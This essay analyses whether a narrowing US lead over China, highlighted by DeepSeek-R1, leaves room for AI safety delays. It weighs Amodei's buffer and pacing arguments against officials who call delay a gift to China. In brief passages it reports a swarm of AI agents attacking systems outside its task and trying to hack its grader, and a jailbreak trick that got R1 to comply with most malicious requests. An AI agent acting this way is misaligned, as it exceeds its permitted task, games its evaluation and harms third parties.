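# Whether a narrower US lead over China leaves less room for safety delays

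## What the lead is, what a safety delay is, and what DeepSeek-R1 changed

The most capable AI models have come from American companies, and Chinese companies have matched them some months later. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether that gap is long enough for the American companies to spend any of it on safety.

Suppose a US company has finished training a model, and its safety staff want two more months to test, for example, whether the model would help an amateur carry out a cyberattack and whether the safeguards against that work. The company believes its closest Chinese rival is six months behind. By simple subtraction, it can wait two months, release the model, and still be four months ahead. If the rival is only two months behind, the same wait uses up the whole lead. Much of the dispute is about whether this subtraction is right, and part of it arises because people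 use "lead" and "delay" to mean different things.

### Months and chips

A frontier model is at or near the highest level of capability that any model has reached. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power (mainly from advanced chips in data centres) that developers use to train models, run them for customers and try out ideas for the next ones. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep compute scarce in China through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment there.

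The US lead over China is how far the best American AI is ahead of the best Chinese AI, and it is commonly measured in two ways. The first is the capability lag, which is the time between a US model reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months. The second is the difference in compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

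These numbers don't have to move together. A developer with a tenth of the chips can still trail by only a few months if it trains efficiently, or if repeating a result takes fewer resources than finding it first. A short lag is also weak evidence of how many experiments a country can run or how many copies of a model it can put to work. So people who use different measures can disagree about whether the US lead is small or large and both be right.

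### Holding back a model and slowing down research

A safety delay is any deliberate postponement for the sake of safety. The company in the example is considering a release delay, which would hold back a finished model for testing or safeguards while research continues. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes did this kind of testing on OpenAI's o1 before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They warned that their results were preliminary and partial, and that nobody should read them as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release. More time would presumably have made the results more complete.

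A company that paces itself, by contrast, deliberately develops more capable models more slowly than it could, for instance by waiting before its next big training run.

During a two-month release delay, the company's researchers keep working on the successor, with the finished model to help them. The company loses two months of sales and of learning from users, but its best technology may stay as far ahead of the rival's as before. Two months of pacing delays the successor as well, so the rival catches up by up to two months. People who favour delay often speak of a safety buffer, the part of a lead that a country could give up for safety while staying ahead. Pacing directly uses up that buffer, while a release delay may use very little of it.

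A release delay could even protect a lead. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a rival can't collect outputs from a model it can't access.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023. On January 20, 2025, it released R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters. DeepSeek (2025) advertised "performance on par with OpenAI-o1" and explicitly allowed users to distill from R1. OpenAI's o1 was the company's first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI announced o1 and released a preview version on September 12, 2024 (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024), a little over four months before R1 came out.

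DeepSeek built R1 in two stages. The first produced DeepSeek-V3, a general language model released in December 2024. The second was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them, either against the known solution of a mathematics problem or by running code on test cases. Training then made the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely. In a trial version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied this directly to the base model, without first showing it human-written examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself went through further rounds of training that made it more readable and more generally useful.

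Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set the finished model beside the December 2024 version of o1. Some of their results, in percent except for the Codeforces rating:

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | programming contests | 2029 | 2061 |
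| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The o1 column comes from OpenAI's own reports, because the DeepSeek researchers had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Epoch AI counted 11 tests with scores for both models and found o1 ahead on six. It also expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, since developers tend to publish tests on which their own models do well. That seems fair. "On par" was still a reasonable description for mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answers, but not for factual recall.

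It was also too generous for longer practical work. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had R1 act as an agent on 76 tasks in areas such as software engineering, cyberattacks and AI research. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about 35 minutes. That was slightly better than o1-preview and roughly level with the best models of September 2024. On a separate set of six AI research problems, R1 did about as well as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and clearly worse than o1. METR spent less than a week adapting its test setup to R1, so these results may understate its abilities. R1's capability lag was therefore about four months on general agent work and more like eight on AI research, the skill that matters most for building the next model.

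Some of the speed may have come from American models. In January 2025, media reported that people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied to *Nature*'s referees that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but they acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, couldn't rule out copying, but he told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed it.

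### What the $5.6 million left out

The claim that attracted the most attention was that DeepSeek had done all this for under $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is for V3, not R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek cautions in the report that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 at the same assumed rental price.

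There is no good reason to think the $5.6 million figure is false. Epoch AI recalculated the computation from the model's size and the amount of training data, and concluded that the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of that design. But the figure covers only the final training run, which is one part of a model's cost, and many commentators compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and a further $944 million to operate, and that the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which it shared with High-Flyer. These are an industry analyst's estimates and DeepSeek has not confirmed them, but they would have to be several hundred times too high for $5.6 million to be a fair summary of what the company had spent.

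The kind of chip matters too. Nvidia designed the H800 after the first export controls of 2022, giving it slower connections between chips so it could keep selling in China. The US government banned it too in October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers found ways to work around the slower connections, so V3 was evidence that a skilled team could do a lot with chips bought before the ban, but much weaker evidence that compute had stopped mattering.

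### Amodei's reading

Within days, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an influential assessment, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that DeepSeek's V3 model came "close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older" and had cost much less to train. People often misquote this as a judgement on R1. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls, so his assessment needs some caution, but his reasoning is explicit enough to check.

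The range seems to come from training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before it. Amodei added that Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests, which would make the real lag longer. In *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a critic objected that the Sonnet with the better coding skills was a newer version than the one whose training Amodei dated. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives the objection some support, since V3 matched the older Sonnet on autonomous tasks but trailed the newer one. Anthropic released the older version in June 2024, six months before V3, and Epoch AI also estimated six months. A lag of six to ten months looks right for the base model, compared with four for the reasoning model built on it.

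Amodei called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper by the time DeepSeek trained V3. V3 was not quite as good, which he counted as another factor of two, so a training cost about an eighth of Sonnet's would have been normal. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, the expected cost was just under $4 million, and DeepSeek spent more than that.

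The fourfold rate is the weak point. Amodei offered it as a guess, although Patel and colleagues cited the same number. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated a rate of 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone. At that rate, the predicted cost would be about $9 million, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend, but by much less than the headlines implied.

Amodei considered R1 a less impressive piece of engineering than V3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that a company could get large gains for around a million dollars, so for the moment anyone with a strong base model could catch up. Amodei expected this to end as companies spent more, and Patel and colleagues also expected it to take longer for one model to match another. In early 2026, however, Epoch AI still put the best open-weight models only four months behind the closed ones. Some researchers gave R1 more credit. Huan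 Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

"The new fact here is that there's a new competitor", Amodei said in an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology. In his view, three to five American companies could already build models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company could too. Others drew a broader conclusion. Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent on January 27, and CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* judged the gap between the two countries narrower than people had assumed.

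### Five positions

People disagree about what the company with the finished model should do. Amodei and others hold that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it for safety work and still be ahead. Their opponents reply that a lead of a few months leaves no room for delay, because a Chinese developer could catch up in any month that American developers give up. People who measure the lead in chips instead of months think the US has enough of an advantage in compute to allow the two months of testing, whatever R1 scored. Another group holds that an open-weight release from China does not change what a US company should deploy, and that the company should look at marginal risk, the danger its own release would add to what is already possible with available models. Some critics also argue that racing defeats the purpose of having a lead, since the lead does not improve safety if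 the country is never willing to use it for that.

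## The view that a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known early statements of this view in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series he published in June 2024, seven months before R1 came out. In the chapter on China, he wrote, "Every month of lead will matter for safety too".

Aschenbrenner's reasoning starts from what he calls an intelligence explosion. Once AI systems can do AI research, they may compress years of progress into months and arrive at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The people in charge would have very little time to find out whether they could still control what they were building. Aschenbrenner thought they might have to pause for six months during the explosion to get more assurance of safety, or move a large share of their compute from making models stronger to making them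 safe. He thought a two-year lead would let them "cash in" part of it for such measures, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety" because they would be too afraid of China getting there first.

He also saw a lead as the way to get an agreement. He thought a treaty between two equal rivals was "fanciful" because a few months' advantage in AI could be decisive, which would give each side a strong reason to cheat. In contrast, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He therefore wanted the US to get clearly ahead first, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs in return for safety rules. The economics writer Noah Smith made a milder version of this argument on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, saying that China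 would be much more likely to cooperate on safety if American capabilities were comfortably ahead.

Aschenbrenner's version of this view has a problem, because the more valuable a lead is, the harder it is to give up any of it. A government that believes a few months could settle the balance of power may never feel that it has a month to spare for safety. A two-year lead would presumably ease that fear, but this is a guess about how frightened governments behave.

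### Two years and six months

In February 2025, soon after R1 came out, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Amodei why he supported export controls after having warned about racing. Amodei answered that the two positions were compatible. If the US and China were even at every stage, he said, both would have every economic and military reason to keep pushing ahead. Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate the US, which he called a dilemma with no options. But if the US were two years ahead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" making sure that American systems are safe.

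The two-year lead was hypothetical. Days earlier, Amodei had estimated that DeepSeek's V3 was seven to ten months behind comparable US models. A quarter of that gap is about two months, which would cover the extra testing that the imaginary company in the first section wanted, but not much of a slowdown in research.

Critics of AI safety legislation argue that if the US slows itself down, China will jump ahead. In the same answer, Amodei called this argument "absolutely correct". So he accepts that delay reduces the US lead, but he disputes that the lead has to be too short to allow any delay.

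Amodei wanted common rules for American AI companies and a US lead over China. The companies compete with each other, but Congress can bind them all with one law, so that none has to fear losing the market to a rival by being cautious. Nobody can pass a law that binds both the US and China. Amodei called their situation "Hobbesian international anarchy" and thought treaties might make things perhaps 10% safer.

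### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The US has a lead over China.
2. The US can keep that lead or lengthen it.
3. The US can give up part of the lead and still be ahead.
4. American companies and the government would use that part for safety.
5. The extra time would make AI less dangerous.

A lead improves safety only if all five claims are true, and a measured capability lag supports only the first. The third can mostly be worked out by subtraction. The fourth is a prediction about what people will do. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both described what a country with a lead could do, but it might do something else, such as release more products. The fifth could also be false, since a company can spend six months on tests and learn very little from them.

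Most of the policy proposals are about the second premise.

### Why export controls

Amodei told ChinaTalk that there are two ways to stay ahead, speeding up and holding the rival back. A country that is six months ahead and wants to be nine months ahead can finish its next model three months sooner, but then it has three months less to make that model safe. If it slows the rival by three months instead, its own developers lose no time. Export controls are meant to slow the rival, which makes them attractive to someone who wants both a lead and caution, in a way that subsidies for American data centres are not. Amodei still expected the US to need "some amount of acceleration", and he admitted that more acceleration would leave less time to be careful.

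Amodei had already argued for strong export controls two weeks before R1, in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). He wrote that R1 made them "even more existentially important", though many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. He explained that the government never designed the controls to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and he assumed some smuggling would happen. A million chips would be much harder to buy in secret because they would cost tens of billions of dollars. On this account, DeepSeek had enough chips to build a near-frontier model in 2025, but its ability to keep doing so would depend on how many more it could get.

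He also considers chips more important than access to any one model or cloud service. A US cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer at once, whereas a developer that owns enough chips can keep making new models. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic made the same argument to a Senate committee in December 2025, saying that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). By contrast, the US can't do much about how many good engineers or power stations China has.

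A lead that depends on chips will not last. Schneider asked Amodei about Nvidia's argument that every chip the US refuses to sell creates a customer for the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Amodei replied that this was probably correct over 10 to 15 years, and that China would probably catch up in that time. He considered it almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or in 2030 at the latest.

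The safety case for export controls depends heavily on Amodei's dates. If he is right, the controls have to work for only a few years, and any boost they give Chinese chipmaking will come too late to matter. But the lead they produce could run out before it is needed if the critical period comes in the late 2030s. People who expect slower AI progress therefore have a reason to reject export controls as a safety measure, even if they share all of Amodei's worries.

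Aschenbrenner welcomed the chip controls but had less faith in them. He thought China could probably make enough chips of its own at a tolerable extra cost, and could build power stations faster than the US. He worried most about theft, because he believed security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal the methods for building advanced models, or the models themselves. Export controls are of limited use against theft. A country with fewer chips could still run a stolen model on a smaller scale, and it would have skipped the months of research that made up the lead. So his first demand was for the companies to lock down their research.

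### From a buffer to a target

Amodei developed the idea further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI. He argued that denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment would slow them down for a few years, and that democracies could use this buffer to build AI more carefully.

The essay also gives his reasons for not delaying longer than the lead allows. Amodei ranked the actors he most feared might use AI to seize power, and put the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first because it already runs a high-tech surveillance state and governs the country most likely to overtake the US in AI. If he is right, a delay that lost the US its lead would replace one danger with another. But he put democracies second, since AI could let a government turn its army or intelligence services on its own citizens without many people's cooperation. AI companies, including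 his own, came fourth. By itself, an American lead reduces only the first of these risks.

At that point Amodei still wanted fairly light regulation, beginning with laws that require companies to publish how they test their models. He said that much stronger action might become necessary but would need better evidence of danger. By June his position had shifted, and he wrote in another essay that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough". He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding weaknesses in software that it could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

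Between those two essays, in May, Anthropic published the policy paper *2028* (2026), which describes two ways the competition might go. In one, the US tightens export controls, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models on a large scale, and speeds up the use of AI in democracies. In the other, it does none of this, and Chinese developers catch up or overtake. Anthropic wanted the first, which it thought might "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" by 2028.

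Anthropic described the lead at the time as "at least several months". If that means the seven months that Epoch AI measured, the target of 12 to 24 months is roughly two to three times as long. Export controls have not produced a lead of that length so far. Anthropic says Chinese developers stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls and by distillation. This is plausible, but it makes the target a forecast of what stricter measures would achieve, and the past four years offer little direct evidence for it. Anthropic also argues that a lead in compute, which is large, reinforces itself because more chips allow more experiments, experiments turn up better training methods, and stronger models then help to build their successors.

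Anthropic also argues that a close race is bad for safety because companies with a rival right behind them are likely to release models faster and skip prudent testing, and governments may avoid passing safety rules for fear of falling behind. The figures it gives alongside this argument are about how careful Chinese developers are. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good reasons to care which country's models are ahead, but they don't show that a narrow lead makes anyone less careful. The American models that did much better were developed in the same close race.

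The paper contains one good example of how being ahead can benefit safety, although Anthropic used it mainly to show how fast AI was advancing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it to everyone. One result was that the developers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Delaying the general release helped because defenders had the model before attackers had anything like it. If a Chinese company had released an equally capable open-weight model the same week, attackers could have looked for the same bugs at the same time.

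None of the three policies in the paper is itself a delay, and one is to speed up AI adoption. Anthropic was asking the government to build the buffer. Amodei did not explain until September how the industry should use one.

### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei argued that the whole industry must pace itself, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

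He also defends the fifth premise, that extra time would reduce risk. When people began calling for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their dangers was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believed that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This argument is better than his 2025 one, which did not explain what the six months would be for. It still relies on his judgement of how quickly safety research would progress, and he gives no estimate of that.

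Under his plan, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
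- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

The first step doesn't depend on a lead, since evaluators can work in a company whether it is ahead or behind, but the second does. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, explains in *The Race to What?* (2026) that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the CCP. If they slow by more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, which Amodei thinks would put the US and the world in "grave danger". Bauschard agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds that Amodei asserts this danger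 more than he demonstrates it.

The condition is hard to reconcile with an extra year or two. A country that is seven months ahead and slows down by twelve ends up five months behind if its rival keeps its pace. To stay ahead, it would have to slow its rival by more than five months in the meantime. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, which can be true only if China also slows down, by agreement or because it lacks chips.

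Amodei was trying for both. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. In 2025 he had been less worried about remote use. According to a passage quoted by the Chinese newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he believed these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he expects AI to matter most geopolitically. This period is again limited and would end between 2029 and 2031, up to a year later than the latest date he gave in 2025.

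In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) has five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI with little human involvement), and pacing the frontier. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not get there first. He wanted the US to seek safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

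He replies briefly to people who object that China will catch up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that the US has other ways of restraining China, that it must weigh the worry about China against the need for safety, and that its advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also backed three bills in Congress on chips and chipmaking equipment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and often criticizes Anthropic, agreed with him on all of this.

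Slowing down still depends on a lead, but Amodei now treats that lead as something the US already has. In February 2025 he hoped export controls would create a margin. By November 2026 he thought the existing margin was enough to begin with. "Reasonable precautions" is a smaller claim than an extra year or two, and he has kept a stricter condition for anything larger. In early December he said he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

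### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic sells access to its models, and Chinese developers give away models that compete with them, so anything that slows those developers down is good for Anthropic's business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei called for pacing when his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Global Times also alleged commercial motives. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of a very strong model, Kimi K3, supporters of open models within the American industry blamed Anthropic for pushing the Trump administration towards a stricter line. Amodei answered that they had misunderstood him and that his objection was to selling chips to China, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

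Amodei has also given a broader answer. He wrote in his essay on DeepSeek that export controls were "not a way to duck the competition", and in Part 2 of the pacing essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. For example, Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China or other restricted countries, and that no other frontier developer had done so. The change must have reduced Anthropic's sales, though it also made it harder for Chinese rivals to distill its models.

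Anthropic's commercial motive is a reason to check whom each premise benefits, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic benefits as soon as export controls slow its Chinese competitors, but the public gets the safety benefit only if someone uses the extra time for safety. Support for limits on Anthropic itself is therefore better evidence of sincerity than support for export controls. The essays of autumn 2026 are stronger evidence in this respect than anything Amodei wrote earlier, because evaluators inside the company and a legal speed limit would constrain Anthropic too. However, a speed limit that applies to every American company tends to protect whichever one is ahead when it takes effect.

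## The view that a narrow lead leaves no room for delay

Amodei's argument for a buffer works only if the US lead is long enough to contain one. He himself called the warning that China would jump ahead "absolutely correct". Many American politicians and some people in the AI industry agree with him about that, but they conclude that the lead is too short for safety delays or binding safety rules.

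### The argument

Its best-known supporters have mostly stated it in a sentence or two, but their remarks fit together into a serious argument.

People who hold this view start from how much is at stake. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", as ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reported. This makes most sense if Aschenbrenner is right about an intelligence explosion, because a few months' lead could then grow into one that the other side never closes. They add that China will not wait, since American laws and voluntary promises don't bind companies in China. They also argue that the harm from a delay is certain, whereas the disaster it is meant to prevent may never happen.

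The last step is weaker than it looks. A two-month delay certainly uses up two months of the lead, but its opponents fear a lasting Chinese victory, which is uncertain, as is the AI disaster the delay is meant to prevent. The proper comparison is therefore between how much the delay raises the first risk and how much it lowers the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises the chance of a Chinese victory by three percentage points and lowers the chance of an AI disaster by one. The delay is then worthwhile only if the disaster would be more than three times as bad as the victory. Bessent would presumably reject it, but someone who thinks the disaster could kill everyone might accept it. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers, and a short lead affects only the added risk of a Chinese victory.

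Forecasts that make a lead more valuable generally make safety checks more valuable too. If AI is about to start building its own successors, a month of lead is very valuable, but so is a month spent checking that people can still control the result. Both are worth less if AI develops more slowly, like most technologies.

### Paris and the Action Plan

Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. His stated objection to heavy regulation was that it "could kill a transformative industry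 just as it's taking off", as CIO Dive reported. That economic objection would hold even if China had no AI industry, so the speech is better evidence of the administration's attitude than of any reasoning about the US lead.

OpenAI gave its reasoning a month later, in its submission to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, wrote that "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". He counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that they would help China, because states can enforce their laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones. He wanted the federal government to shield companies from state rules on the security of frontier models and offer them voluntary testing instead. He cited SB 1047 as an example of such a rule. This California bill, which the governor vetoed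 in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans.

Lehane has a point about enforcement, especially for open-weight models released abroad. But he doesn't estimate how many months of delay a law like SB 1047 would cause. A company can write a safety plan while its models are training, so the law might take some staff time but cause no delay. He also used the lead to argue about copyright, saying that letting American models keep learning from copyrighted material would avoid "forfeiting our AI lead to the PRC". A company can make this argument against almost any rule it dislikes, so there is good reason to ask each time how many months the rule would add.

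Others shared OpenAI's concern about China's rapid progress, which Just Security found in nearly every submission it reviewed. In the finished plan, available as ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It wanted to keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, though it accepted that states could pass "prudent laws".

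*America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Bessent was calling China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, above safety or job losses. He also said China was willing to discuss AI only "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". Aschenbrenner had also thought that a lead would bring China into negotiations, but he wanted to use up some of that lead once they began.

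### The response to the September 2026 calls

The largest test of this view came when the industry asked to slow down. Amodei published his pacing essay on September 12, 2026. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI work backed a coordinated slowdown the same day, and that more than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favour of one.

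A reporter asked President Trump about it the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. He said the US was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but said people were "bringing up things that won't happen". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also reports that he thinks winning would itself help deal with the risks.

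On Monday he went much further, calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax in six social media posts and accusing Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" (RTL Today, *I am the hoax buster*, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, he also argued that any slowdown would squander the lead over China. His adviser David Sacks had for some time blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

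Trump gave two reasons, and they need separate answers. If the danger is a hoax, a delay is pointless however far ahead of China the US is, so the size of the lead matters only to someone who thinks the danger might be real.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took the danger more seriously. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but he also said that "China will overlap us" if the government regulated AI (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he asked Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium". He said the US would lose its edge under a moratorium, and that companies could regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should."

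Those two statements are hard to combine. A company that voluntarily slows down by two months loses as much ground to China as one that Congress forces to slow down. Johnson might reply that companies know better than Congress when to stop. But Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would slow down only with some assurance that the other would not take advantage. This is a reason to expect self-regulation to produce too little delay.

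Johnson was closer to Amodei on other points than the headlines implied. He told reporters that AI needed independent auditors and transparency from developers, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). The first step in Amodei's plan was also to let outsiders check companies' safety practices. Amodei's plan never included the moratorium Johnson ruled out, though Senator Bernie Sanders had called for an immediate pause the week before.

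Bessent added that government would not be the companies' "liability shield", telling them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). OpenAI had asked for liability protections in its 2025 submission. Liability can slow a release even without a safety law, because a company that expects to pay for the harm its model does has a reason to test it for longer.

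Trump became more open to AI guardrails over the autumn. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add them in late September because he wanted to preserve US leadership, although he and Xi Jinping agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. In November he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not put the US in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. It was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

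Trump was wrong about China, which since August 2023 has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. The assessment is mostly about banned content, though, and does little to slow research. His condition is also surprisingly more permissive than Amodei's, because a country that only wants to avoid a deep second place could give up its whole lead and a little more. Trump probably didn't mean it that way, since he has often said he wants to win. Still, he had moved from rejecting guardrails in general to objecting to those that would set the US back too far, and supporters of the buffer view also have to decide how large a setback is acceptable.

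### "A gift to China"

Commentators outside government attacked Amodei's plan on the same grounds. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argued that there are two ways to win, by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that the plan threatens both. He pointed out that people had downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. In his reading, Amodei wants every model to have an owner who can withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model that strangers have downloaded.

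If a law did require that, it would rule out open-weight releases at the frontier, affecting American ones first. Bessent, who was worried about the same market, had told Congress the day before that the US needed more open-source AI to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). But downloads measure how widely people use a model, not the capability lag or the difference in compute. If Anthropic holds back a closed model for two months of testing, Qwen's position among open models stays much the same.

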